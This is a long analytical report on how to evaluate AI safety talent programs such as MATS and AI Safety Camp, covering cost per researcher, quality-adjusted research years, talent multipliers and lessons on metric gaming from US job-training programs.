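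Counting papers doesn't avoid the problem, because a paper that mainly advances capabilities counts as much as one that reduces risk. Arb Research acknowledged that assessing quality could change its conclusion that creating new researchers was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. In reply to comments from MATS, it said it had treated effects it couldn't measure as negligible to keep its estimate conservative. Leaving out an effect is conservative when the effect is a benefit, such as making existing researchers more productive. But treating all new researchers as equally good could make the estimate too high, since their work could be worth much less than average.

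Two of Arb's founders are on the organisers' list of camp alumni, and the assessment names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp produced.

A critic commenting on a fundraising appeal by AI Safety Camp objected to counting researchers at all. He argued that a few people have most of the impact, so the total value of the research alumni produce is a better measure. He found only two papers from 2022 or later on the list of those that came from the camp, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. A former participant replied that the list had only eight papers, so the rate hadn't obviously fallen, and that paper counts don't track the quality of research organisations much either. An organiser pointed out that the list left out everything alumni had published since the camp, where she expected most of the value to be.

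The critic is right that a headcount can miss most of the value. But he didn't have time to assess alumni's later research, and adding up its value would require agreement about which research is valuable. Even the camp's two organisers disagreed about that. One believed nobody could make advanced AI safe, and accepted only projects meant to stop its development. The other thought alignment was probably possible, and accepted almost any project with a reasonable plan because the solution might be something nobody had thought of yet. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was unexcited by almost all the proposed research directions and recommended against funding it. Panels chosen by each of these three people might rank the same projects very differently.

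Programs have to make such judgements anyway. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 scholars, but it expected to accept only 80. MATS chose among the mentors by asking experts with a range of views about the mentors' research directions. An evaluator could use a similar panel to judge alumni's work, but should choose different experts. Otherwise, alumni would score well partly because the judges had already picked research agendas they liked.

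### Organisations founded by alumni

Founders are worth counting separately because they can create jobs and research agendas for other people. MATS says that 10% of alumni have co-founded active AI safety startups and that alumni have started more than 30 initiatives. A year earlier, its 10% figure covered only people who had graduated before 2025. Counting only active startups doesn't show how many have closed.

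*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of MATS's leaders, argues that founders multiply the number of people who can do useful work. It reports that applications for MATS fellowships are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in research is growing only 1.25-fold. The author, who declares a conflict of interest as a founder, infers from this that the field needs more organisations. If so, someone who creates ten good jobs may contribute more than someone who fills one. But new organisations also take staff and grants that existing ones could have used, so an evaluator should not credit the founder with everything the organisation does.

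Apollo Research is the case MATS cites most. Marius Hobbhahn says it "almost certainly" would not have happened without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let them get to know one another and see each other's research before committing to anything. Hobbhahn has since become a MATS mentor, which is another reason to check his account with the other founders.

AI Safety Camp also lists two Apollo founders among its alumni, so Apollo may have needed both programs. An Apollo researcher who donated to the camp said there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without it, and thought four of the six people on his team had attended.

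MATS's role in the founding of Timaeus is less clear. Jesse Hoogland, its executive director, became interested in how AI systems develop during training while at MATS, then helped organise two conferences that led to Timaeus's research agenda. He credits MATS with his change of career, calling it the "inflection point" that set him up to become a safety researcher, but his account doesn't show whether he or someone else would have founded a similar organisation without it.

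A few such cases could justify a program's past spending. Suppose Apollo accounted for half the value of everything MATS alumni had done, and MATS deserved full credit for the other half. MATS would be responsible for 97.5% of the total value if Apollo had a 5% chance of existing without MATS, and 75% if that chance were 50%. MATS would still look valuable at 75%, but only if Apollo was as valuable as its supporters think.

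Such cases are a much weaker guide to what future cohorts will do. If a program has produced one major organisation from its first few hundred fellows, the long-run average number of major organisations from that many fellows could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. A funder deciding whether to pay for another cohort should therefore look at how the program helps founders, for example by introducing them to each other, and whether it still does so.

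### Blind review against comparable work

A better test would have experts compare work by fellows with work by similar people who didn't attend, without knowing which was which. No program appears to have published such a comparison. MATS's graded research plans come closest, but they have no comparison group.

Near-miss applicants would be the natural comparison group for fellows, but many won't have had three months of paid time to do research. Comparing fellows' final projects with work that near-misses did in their spare time would mostly measure the effect of the stipend. An evaluator could instead wait a year, then pay people in both groups to spend a week on the same research task. Having participants work alone would also separate their ability from their mentors' ideas. The evaluator should follow up with people who decline the task, since the most successful may be too busy to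 take part.

Reviewers would score each piece without seeing names or employers. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of ρ, the reliability of the average of k reviewers' scores is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between reviewers' scores is 0.3, using three reviewers instead of one raises the reliability of the average score from 0.3 to 0.56. If the program improves fellows' work by half a standard deviation, a study would need about 210 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect with one reviewer per piece, and about 110 with three. A single round of MATS would supply almost 110 fellows, but finding as many good applicants who narrowly missed admission would take longer. Having three reviewers for each of the 220 pieces would also require 660 reviews, which is a lot to ask of senior researchers.

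The reviewers should include people who disagree about how to make AI safe, and the evaluator should report each camp's scores separately. If every camp prefers the fellows' work, the result doesn't depend on which camp is right. If only one does, a funder can decide whether to trust that camp. Reviewers could also mark any piece they would rather have than ten typical ones, because an average on a ten-point scale would hide the large differences in value that job counts also miss.

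## Models of cost per researcher and talent multipliers

A funder who knows how many people a program brought into AI safety, and how good they are, still has to decide whether they were worth the cost. The funder can divide the program's spending by the number of researchers it added, or calculate a talent multiplier, which is the research time the program adds to the field divided by the skilled time spent running it. Both methods require an estimate of the program's effect, which hardly anyone has measured. Overestimating that effect by a factor of two halves the estimated cost per researcher and doubles the estimated multiplier.

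### The cost of a researcher at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 for the assessment that avoided judging research quality. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published it in January 2024 and disclosed that Yagudin and Arb's other director, Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but he invited both directors and the camp's organisers to comment on the draft.

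He and his colleagues surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer, they also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had since published something other than their camp project and its follow-ups. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so they had plausibly changed course towards AI safety. In the survey, four people called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

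The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 participants. The table applies those costs to each possible conversion rate.

| Who counts as a new researcher | Rate | Cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First published after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) | $2,900 to $14,400 |
| Same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | $7,600 to $37,900 |
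| Called the camp pivotal, as a share of respondents | 4 of 24 (16.7%) | $3,600 to $18,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,500 to $187,500 |

Holton and Yagudin thought 7.9% was the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the rate was 5–10%. The resulting costs range from $6,000 (the low budget at 10%) to $60,000 (the high budget at 5%). Their summary gives only the two middle figures, $12,000 (the low budget at 5%) and $30,000 (the high budget at 10%).

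Eight people out of 101 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so chance alone could produce a wider range than theirs. A bigger problem is that nobody knows what the eight would have done without the camp. They had all signed up for a camp about AI safety, so some would probably have published eventually anyway.

The 1.6% is a floor only in one respect. It assumes that the camp made no difference to any of the 225 people who didn't reply, but it takes the four who did at their word. If two of them were exaggerating, the rate falls to 0.8% and the cost per researcher doubles. (Elsewhere in the assessment the number of such respondents is five, which would lower the last row to $30,000 to $150,000.)

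Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and small projects. The fund's grants for learning AI safety skills averaged $53,000 a year. Holton and Yagudin generously assumed that every such grant produced a researcher who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field, and concluded that the camp costs about the same or less per researcher. At 1.6% and the higher budget, the camp costs about three and a half times as much.

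But a grant and the camp aren't really substitutes. A grant pays someone's living costs for a year, while the camp is a part-time program that many people combine with a job. One alumnus wrote in response to the assessment that he had started at the camp, then done two rounds of MATS, and was now living on research grants. The camp accounts for a small share of what it cost to make him a researcher, and presumably for a small share of the credit.

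### Filling in for people who didn't reply

The tenfold gap between 16.7% and 1.6% comes entirely from what one assumes about non-respondents. ML4Good's 2026 assessment of its bootcamps deals with the same problem by extrapolating from the alumni who answered. A simple way to do this is to estimate the success rate among all alumni as

[s + k × (s / m) × (N − m)] / N

where N is the number of alumni, m the number who replied, and s the number of successes among them. The factor k is how likely non-respondents are to have succeeded, relative to respondents. For AI Safety Camp, k = 1 gives 16.7% and k = 0 gives 1.6%. The 7.9% that Arb preferred corresponds to a k of about 0.42, which is plausible.

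An evaluator can estimate k by tracing a random sample of the people who didn't reply. Because ML4Good gave its response rate, a funder can see how much its result depends on extrapolation. But even a perfect extrapolation shows only how many alumni had a good outcome. If a third of those alumni needed the bootcamp to achieve it, the cost per added career is three times the cost per outcome.

Carolina Oliveira, who used to work at ML4Good, said in an interview that its founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. That may be right, but people willing to spend eight days at a bootcamp are probably already more committed than those who come to a talk, so selection could explain the bootcamp's better results.

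### Quality-adjusted research years

Cost per researcher treats all researchers as equally valuable. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a unit meant to correct for this, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

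| Input | How the center set it |
|---|---|
| Labour | 2,000 hours make a year |
| Role | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine-learning researcher 1 |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness 1, trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model) 10, topics it considers of little relevance 0 |
| Productivity | A fraction of the person's career peak |
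| Time | Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay |
| Staying | The chance that the person still works in AI |

The expected QARYs from one participant are

role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time × staying) dt

over the next 60 years. The program's benefit is this total with the program minus the total without it, added up over everyone who takes part. In the center's simplest example, a $100,000 program gives each of 100 scientists a 1% chance of switching from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness for 60 years. Ignoring discounting and changes in productivity, each contributes 0.6 QARYs, so the program produces 60, or 600 per million dollars.

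The center modelled three programs for professionals, all at machine-learning conferences. A companion model covers four programs for students, including the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students and the center's own summer course for undergraduates. Both models use two hypothetical grants as benchmarks.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
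| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Benchmark: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Benchmark: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

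There is reason to doubt the estimate for the social event in the top row. The event cost about $15 per guest, which implies roughly 350 guests, and staff counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The model credits each guest with over 0.4 QARYs on average, because it assumes that attending made their research very slightly more relevant for many years and because many guests were professors, whose time it weights ten times as heavily as a scientist's. If attending did not make their research more relevant, the event had no benefit.

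The Center for AI Safety estimated how the programs changed participants' research without measuring it directly. It asked people familiar with the programs what participants worked on and how the program might have changed it, then adjusted the answers for consistency. It calls this "not a robust method" for such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group. It also warns that plausible views about relevance could change the results more than a thousandfold.

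Readers of the student model asked how the center had chosen its ability adjustments. It rated Atlas participants at about 1.1 and summer-course students at about 0.9, which hardly affects the rankings. The benchmark scientist's rating of 10 matters much more. The center compares this rating to assuming that a funder can reliably pick unusually productive researchers. One reader couldn't find the figure in the published code and asked where it came from, but got no answer in the discussion. With an ability of 1, the scientist would score 17 per million dollars instead of 170, and the summer course would look slightly better than hiring a scientist, so the comparison depends on a guess about how well funders choose people.

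The 20% discount is just as influential. Together with changes in productivity and people leaving AI, it lowers the professional programs' scores by a factor of about 14, and some student programs' scores by 50 or more, because students take years to start doing research. In the comments on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Arb tried to convert its own result into QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work each, AI Safety Camp produced 333 QARYs per million dollars. A reader pointed out that with a 20% discount even an endless career counts as only five years. After discounting, and counting only the half of recruits it guessed would become scientists, Arb got about 75. It added that a three-year delay before people start would halve this, which would bring the total reduction from changed assumptions to almost ninefold.

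Models like these are useful for finding out which assumptions matter. The center intended them as a starting point for discussion and described the inputs as "first-pass guesses", so the table is not a sound basis for choosing between a student group and a social.

### What a fellow costs

Fellowships cost far more per person than courses or camps. For its ten-week autumn 2026 program, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month (about $11,500 in total) and a computing budget of $8,000 a month (about $18,400 in total). A fellow who used the whole computing budget would cost about $30,000 before housing, meals, travel, offices and staff. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, paid fellows £6,000 to £8,000 in early 2026, plus meals and help with travel, accommodation and computing. AI Safety Camp's proposed budgets came to $600 to $3,000 per participant, and BlueDot's 2022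 course cost about £440 per participant.

If a fellowship costs $30,000 per fellow and raises the share of fellows who enter the field by 15 percentage points, each added researcher costs $200,000. If the increase is only 3 points, each costs $1 million. Part of that money pays for research, though, since fellows work full time and most of the $30,000 goes to computing. If the research each fellow does during the program is worth $15,000, the cost per added researcher in the 15-point case falls to $100,000.

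Average costs can also mislead a funder who is deciding whether to expand a program. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026 and designs its programs so that each extra participant costs little. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people in one round. The next place could cost much less than the average, but the person who fills it may also be less likely to enter the field.

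### The multiplier argument

Advocates of field-building usually argue in terms of time rather than money. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal asks the reader to compare spending a little time on direct work, such as safety research, with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their life. The second option nearly doubles the reader's lifetime impact.

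She says the argument depends on how good the reader's own direct work would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Most of her evidence, including the 2023 workforce survey, is about how easy people are to persuade. She says she has no rigorous way to compare direct work with field-building, but she thinks many recent hires at organisations such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start a field-building organisation, and would achieve more by doing so. Her example also assumes that the friend wouldn't have entered the field anyway, and programs that select strong applicants can't assume this about their participants.

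For a program with N fellows, the multiplier is

M = N × Δ × L / S

where Δ is the rise in the share who enter the field, L the years each of them works there, and S the years of skilled staff time the program uses. With 60 fellows, a 15-point rise, five years each and ten staff-years, M is 60 × 0.15 × 5 / 10 = 4.5. With a three-point rise it is 0.9, so the staff would have added more research time by doing research themselves.

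Even a multiplier of 4.5 isn't enough if a year of the staff's own research would be worth five years of an average fellow's. The multiplier has to exceed that ratio, which is Bergal's first premise stated numerically.

Acceleration, attrition and displacement can all go into the same formula:

M = (1 − d) × N × (Δ × L + a × t) / (S + m)

Here d is the share of the added work that displaces equally good work by others, a is the share of fellows who would have come anyway but start t years sooner, and m is mentors' time. The table adds one invented assumption at a time to the 15-point example.

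| Assumption added | Research years gained | Skilled years spent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years of work from each added person | 45.0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| A fifth of those remaining leave each year | 30.3 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 24 other fellows start six months sooner | 42.3 | 10 | 4.2 |
| A third of the gain is displacement | 28.2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Mentors' time | 28.2 | 16 | 1.8 |

If the rise is three points and everything else stays the same, the multiplier is about 0.8, and two-thirds of the gain comes from acceleration. Kidd's argument that MATS mainly speeds people up therefore matters most if the program brings in few people who would never have come otherwise.

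People also disagree about the number of useful years. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. If newcomers' work matters for only two years, the figure in the first row of the table falls from 4.5 to 1.8. Another commenter replied that little of the field's impact comes from research, and that policy and public communication matter more. A third pointed out that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year. Both replies support continuing programs that prepare people for useful work quickly, but they are weaker support for programs aimed at people who need several more years of education.

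The multiplier also leaves out the cost of supporting researchers. The 45 years in the example cost $3.6 million at $80,000 a year, Arb's rough estimate of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid to support a researcher. Holton and Yagudin argue that a philanthropist gets those years almost free if governments or companies pay the salaries, but has to give up other projects if the same few funders pay. Kidd objected to comparing the cost of training someone with the cost of a year's research, because the field can't have the research without the training. He thinks mentorship is the main constraint, not money.

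### Time that budgets leave out

If Kidd is right, the most important cost of a fellowship is mentors' time, which doesn't appear in MATS's accounts because its mentors volunteer. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a program with 60 fellows would need about 50. If each mentor spends four hours a week for 12 weeks, the total is 2,400 hours, or 1.2 working years. The last row of the table lists this as six working years, assuming an experienced researcher's hour is worth five of a typical staff member's. The ratio could be higher for the mentors most in demand.

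Mentoring can also train the mentors, which would offset some of the research time they give up. In his comments on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Kidd said that several MATS mentors, including Neel Nanda, credit the program with helping them learn to lead research. One of AI Safety Camp's organisers replied that the camp deliberately sets a lower bar for project leaders so that it can have many more of them and take more participants. Some of these leaders are learning to lead as they go. A project leader's time at the camp is therefore partly training, while a MATS mentor's time is more often taken from established research.

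Applicants also spend time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records 22 hours of work by one unsuccessful MATS applicant, including four on the general application and 13 on applications to particular research streams. If those two figures were typical of summer 2026, when 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the stream stage, applicants spent about 19,000 hours, or nearly ten working years, which is as much as the entire staff time in the example. People who didn't become fellows would have spent about nine-tenths of those hours. Some of the work may be useful elsewhere, since the same applicant advised polishing the general application and reusing it for other programs.

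Some fellows also finish and can't find a job in the field. If 12 of 60 fellows each search for six months and give up, their searches take up another six years of skilled people's time. Kidd says many MATS scholars had, or could have had, highly paid jobs in industry. They may therefore recover quickly, but they will still have lost income.

Those who do find work in AI safety give up other work to do it. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Neither example shows how much good is lost on average. If the work people leave does half as much good as the work they move to, the program's net benefit is half what the multiplier implies.

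The most serious omission from these models is harm, which could make the total negative. A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that concern about AI risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if these count as results of field-building, it has probably done more harm than good. Others replied that if field-building is blamed for the companies, it should also be credited with the whole movement to reduce the risk, without which the world would be less prepared. Multipliers cannot settle this dispute because they count years of work without measuring whether the work helps. A funder who accepts the commenter's view would need to judge each program by where it sends people.

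### Whether the field has room

The amount of displacement to assume depends on how many graduates are looking for jobs. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Żurek had been around AI safety for only four months when she wrote it, and she warns that she relied heavily on a few organisations, particularly MATS.

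BlueDot estimated that the field has about 2,000 people. If it grows by 25% a year, the rate that *AI safety undervalues founders* gives for research staff, it will add 500 jobs, and replacing a tenth of the existing staff will open 200 more. For 80% of fellows to end up in the field, as MATS reports for its earlier alumni, there would need to be 1,600 to 2,000 openings. The field would have to grow by 70% to 90% in a year to provide that many, even if nobody else applied for the jobs.

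The shortage may be less severe than that. More than a tenth of fellows go on to another fellowship, so some people finish two in the same year. Others return to a degree program. If the estimate includes part-time programs such as SPAR, many graduates will already have jobs. Some employers run fellowships partly to recruit. More than 40% of the first cohort in the *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* later joined Anthropic full time, though Anthropic might have filled those jobs anyway. The field could also grow faster with more funding. One commenter on Bergal's essay expects a large increase in donations from Anthropic staff, which would make good people and projects scarcer than funding.

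Still, applying placement rates from 2023 or 2024 to the much larger cohorts of 2026 would be a mistake. When the number of jobs is the limit, an additional fellow can get one only by displacing somebody else. In the formula, d then rises towards 1 and the multiplier falls towards zero, however good the teaching is.

More money would not remove every constraint. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes organisations that hire very selectively because they have too few experienced researchers to supervise juniors. Żurek finds research managers particularly scarce, and notes that they don't need to be great researchers themselves. She also thinks a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. If one manager lets an organisation employ four juniors who would otherwise have left the field, training that manager adds five people to the field. Training a fifth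 junior instead would add no one, because that junior would also lack a manager.

Few programs train people for such roles, although MATS added a track in founding and field-building in autumn 2026. Żurek still sees a case for new research programs if they recruit more senior people or fill particular gaps. She has much less evidence outside technical research. She found almost nothing public and recent about what policy organisations need, and no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

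## How chosen metrics change the programs

When a funder rewards programs for scoring well on a metric, the people who run them have a reason to raise the score, even in ways that help nobody. A measure that becomes a target therefore stops being a good measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. For example, a placement rate could be a rough guide to which fellowships are useful, but a much worse one once funders base grants on it.

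### Ways to raise a placement rate

In the earlier notation, a program's published placement rate is

E(Y₁ − Y₀ | A) + E(Y₀ | A) + m

The published share of a program's participants who enter the field is the sum of three terms. The first is the program's effect on the people it accepts, the second is the share of them who would have entered the field anyway, and the third, m, is the amount by which the published figure overstates the true one. A funder wants programs to raise the first term, but can't tell from the published figure which term has risen. Better teaching raises the first term slowly and may not raise it at all. A program can raise the second term immediately by admitting people who are already on their way into the field, and it can raise m by quoting the most flattering of several figures.

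The definition of success can also change what a program does for its fellows. If the funder counts only jobs at well-known safety organisations, staff have less reason to encourage a fellow to join a government department, even if the fellow would do more good there. Steering fellows to familiar employers also avoids arguments about whether their jobs count. If a program stops counting outcomes after six months, as BlueDot does, a quick placement scores better than a PhD that leads to more useful work later.

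Nobody has measured how often AI safety programs change in response to the metrics used to judge them. The best evidence on how metrics change programs comes from American job training, where the government used a formula to reward programs for their results for most of two decades.

### Training centres and their deadlines

The Job Training Partnership Act funded about 620 local training centres. The government set targets for trainees' employment and wages, and centres that met them could receive up to 20–30% on top of their regular budgets. Staff couldn't take the money as bonuses, but Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) argue in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* that the awards had a strong influence, partly because they built reputations. AI safety programs could therefore respond to a published figure even if no grant formally depends on it.

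The law called for measures of how much training increased earnings. That would have required estimating what trainees would have earned without the training, so the Department of Labor instead measured whether they had jobs and what they earned soon after the program. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) and *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) describe how centres responded.

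| Rule | What some centres did | What changed next |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how long a trainee stayed on the books (1970s) | Kept people listed for two or three years after last contact, so that they never counted as failures | Centres had to close a file after 90 days without services |
| Employment counted on the day the file closed | Closed files at once for people with jobs, and waited up to 90 days for the others | The department switched to employment in the 13 weeks after closing |
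| Employment counted up to 13 weeks after closing | Paid for childcare and transport, and pressed employers to keep people until then | The successor program counted retention after six months |
| Centres chose when to enrol someone | Helped people look for work, and enrolled them only once they had found it | From 1992, centres had to enrol people when they assessed them |
| Cost per trainee in work | Favoured quick help with job searches over longer training | The department dropped the measure in 1990 |

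Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centres had reported them on the day training ended instead of waiting, so a centre that reported 65% would have reported about 52%. A centre just above its target in June could also keep unemployed trainees on its books until the next year's count began, while one far above the target, or too far below to reach it, could take them off its books without changing whether it met the target.

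This behaviour may also have harmed training. Centres that manipulated the timing most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, and *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) concludes that the manipulation damaged the organisation's true goal. However, the manipulation was not randomly assigned, and badly run centres might both train people poorly and spend more effort on their figures.

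Fellowships are less able to use these tricks because each cohort starts and finishes on fixed dates, but they still choose which graduates to count and when.

### Whom the centres admitted

The targets also gave centres a reason to cream-skim. Barnow and Smith cite a study of Tennessee which estimated that the placement rate would have been 61.6% instead of 70.7% if eligible people had taken part at random. But many eligible people had steady jobs or had never heard of the program, so staff decisions explain only part of the difference. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the one site in the trial with reliable data on every applicant, staff favoured people with worse job prospects, apparently to help those in most need.

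The incentive became stronger in 2000, when the successor program stopped automatically adjusting targets for how disadvantaged trainees were. A brief government survey of several states found that enrolments had halved. Start-up problems may explain some of the fall, but some local offices were registering only people who seemed likely to succeed.

The cream-skimming that did occur seems to have wasted little money. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) estimates that women in the bottom fifth by earnings gained nothing over 18 months, while most of the others gained about $800 each, whatever their rank. So a centre that chose the stronger of two women above the bottom fifth improved its figures without much changing the benefit of training. This conclusion assumes that people would rank in the same order with or without training,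 and it may not carry over to fellowships.

### Whether the targets predicted the effects

Short-term targets would still be useful if the trainees who did well on them were also the ones training had helped most. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) tested this with data from the randomised trial. They sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling and training centre. For each group, they estimated the effect of training on earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, then compared it with the group's average result on the official measures.

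The correlation between measured outcomes and the program's effects was essentially zero, and many of the estimated relationships were negative. In one comparison, each extra dollar of hourly pay at the end of the program went with a $465 larger effect on earnings, but the standard error was $395 and pay explained only 3% of the variation. Measures taken three months after people left usually predicted the effects even less well.

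Some of the weakness is noise, because estimates for small groups are imprecise, but other studies found similar results. Of the seven studies that Barnow and Smith review, including this one, only one found a consistently useful relationship between performance measures and earnings gains. That study covered a program that trained welfare recipients for a single job, home health aide. In the Job Corps, a training program for disadvantaged young people, centres that ranked in the top third nationally three years running did not have systematically larger effects than centres in the bottom third. A funder who ranks fellowships by placement rate is making much the same comparison.

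One possible reason is that good training leads some people to continue their education, which lowers their earnings for a while but raises them later. Similarly, a fellow who starts a PhD lowers a program's six-month job count, even if the degree helps their career later. Short-term figures may work better for a narrow program, such as a bootcamp for operations staff, than for one whose alumni go into research, policy and graduate school.

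### Documented cases and suspicions

Among programs that train or advise people for AI safety, the clearest case of a metric changing a program is 80,000 Hours' 2017 plan-change target. Staff dropped the target because it favoured many small changes over the larger ones they wanted.

Thomas-Walters found that LASR gives its placement rate only in recruitment posts and Talos only in an appeal for donations, and that neither has published an impact report. She says that programs that do publish reports, such as MATS and ARENA, give more modest figures and discuss their limitations. She also found that some organisations give different job figures on different pages, which she attributes to updates rather than dishonesty. Recruiters and fundraisers naturally quote good results, so this pattern is a reason to ask for the underlying data, but it's weak evidence that the figures have changed how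 anyone runs a program.

The evidence about student groups is weaker still, because it consists of criticisms of a metric's definition, not reports of organisers changing their behaviour. CEA's target of eight highly engaged graduates a year could encourage organisers to value devotion to the group over useful work, which Schmidt gives as one reason Impact Academy didn't adopt the measure. He also objected that it scores everyone 0 or 1, although some people will do far more good than others. His replacement partly shares the first problem, because it counts posts on the effective altruism movement's own forum among a fellow's promising outputs.

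Critics have also said that career advice pushed people towards effective altruism employers. In a debate around 2019, one blamed 80,000 Hours' points system, which seemed to give ten points when a student decided to aim for a job at CEA and one point when a student chose an economics PhD. 80,000 Hours replied that it scored cases individually and considered whether people followed through, and that only 25% of its top-rated career changes were at such employers. Another participant thought 25% was high for so few organisations. 80,000 Hours said the figure partly reflected where its contacts were.

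Status may have mattered more than points. Working for a well-known effective altruism organisation was an easy way to show commitment, and those were the vacancies people heard about. The person who started the debate thought technical AI safety had largely avoided the problem, because machine-learning PhDs and jobs at AI labs were also high-status.

Effective altruists use the term "meta trap" for a related worry about chains of organisations that each measure their effect on the next. One organisation might count the large student groups it supports, while the groups count people who pledge to donate and the charities count the goods they distribute. Each could improve its own figure without helping the next organisation much. A student group, for example, might use free food and social pressure to collect pledges that students soon forget. If four organisations in a chain each overstate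 their results by 25%, and each bases its estimate on the next one's, the first will overstate the final benefit by a factor of about 2.4 (1.25⁴).

The person who gave this example did not believe it described the real organisations, though they suspected that pledges from student groups were worth less than average. In a real case from job training, a centre in Cook County, Illinois, gave its contractors higher targets than its own so that it would still succeed if a few of them failed. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, which funds student groups. Kairos's count of people in full-time safety jobs avoids part of the problem because it measures the result at the end of this chain rather than the number of groups.

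### Arguments for measuring anyway

A funder who ignores every figure has to rely on reputation. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suspected that many funders already award grants on trust, because people who expect advanced AI soon would rather fund what looks most promising than wait for data. Reputation can mislead as badly as a placement rate, and it favours people the funder already knows.

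Another commenter argued, by contrast, that programs obviously work, so a program should choose a short-term metric, reward a talented manager for improving it and stop worrying about impact. The Department of Labor tried something similar, and its experience is a strong argument against tying rewards to such a metric. It is a weaker argument against using one to spot problems, such as a session that half the participants skip.

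MATS deliberately chooses strong people to speed their entry into the field, so Kidd would reject the charge of cream-skimming. That is a fair defence of its admissions policy, but it doesn't justify judging MATS by its placement rate, which gives full credit for a fellow who would have started the same job on the same day without the program. Rewarding MATS for how much sooner its fellows start work would avoid this problem, because admitting someone who already has a job offer would add nothing to its score.

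### Safeguards

Using several measures helps only if they don't all improve for the same bad reason. The successor to the job-training program had 17 measures, but admitting people with good prospects would have raised many of them. An AI safety funder could track both the placement rate and the share of fellows who had no previous contact with the field. That share usually falls when a program admits more people already involved in the field. 80,000 Hours reports several figures, but many of them count activity rather than results.

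Funders can also adjust targets for whom a program admits, as the Department of Labor did before 2000. In the earlier invented example, a program that taught nothing placed 74% of its carefully chosen fellows, and a useful one placed 41% of people drawn at random. If a funder knew that 74% and 26% of them would have entered the field anyway, the adjusted scores would be 0 and 15 points, which puts the programs in the right order. In practice, funders would have to predict those rates from application forms. A model based only on past participants would compare a program with similar programs rather than with no program. One job-training study that Barnow and Smith review found that even adjusted outcomes were at best weakly related to the true effects.

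Programs that define their outcomes before surveying alumni, as ML4Good did, have less room to adjust definitions and dates afterward. Experience with job training suggests that they could also count everyone who accepts a place and schedule follow-up a fixed time after the admission decision, so that staff can't improve the outcome rate by choosing when someone joins or leaves.

Outside assessors have less reason to flatter a program. Of the 17 programs in the audit, only AI Safety Camp has commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. Kidd thinks it did so because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programs had little need to. He would welcome an independent evaluator for AI safety like GiveWell, which assesses charities, and says he would fund one if that weren't a conflict of interest. In the meantime, other commenters wanted Coefficient Giving to publish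 its own investigations. One of them pointed out that choosing the best available grant differs from estimating a program's effects.

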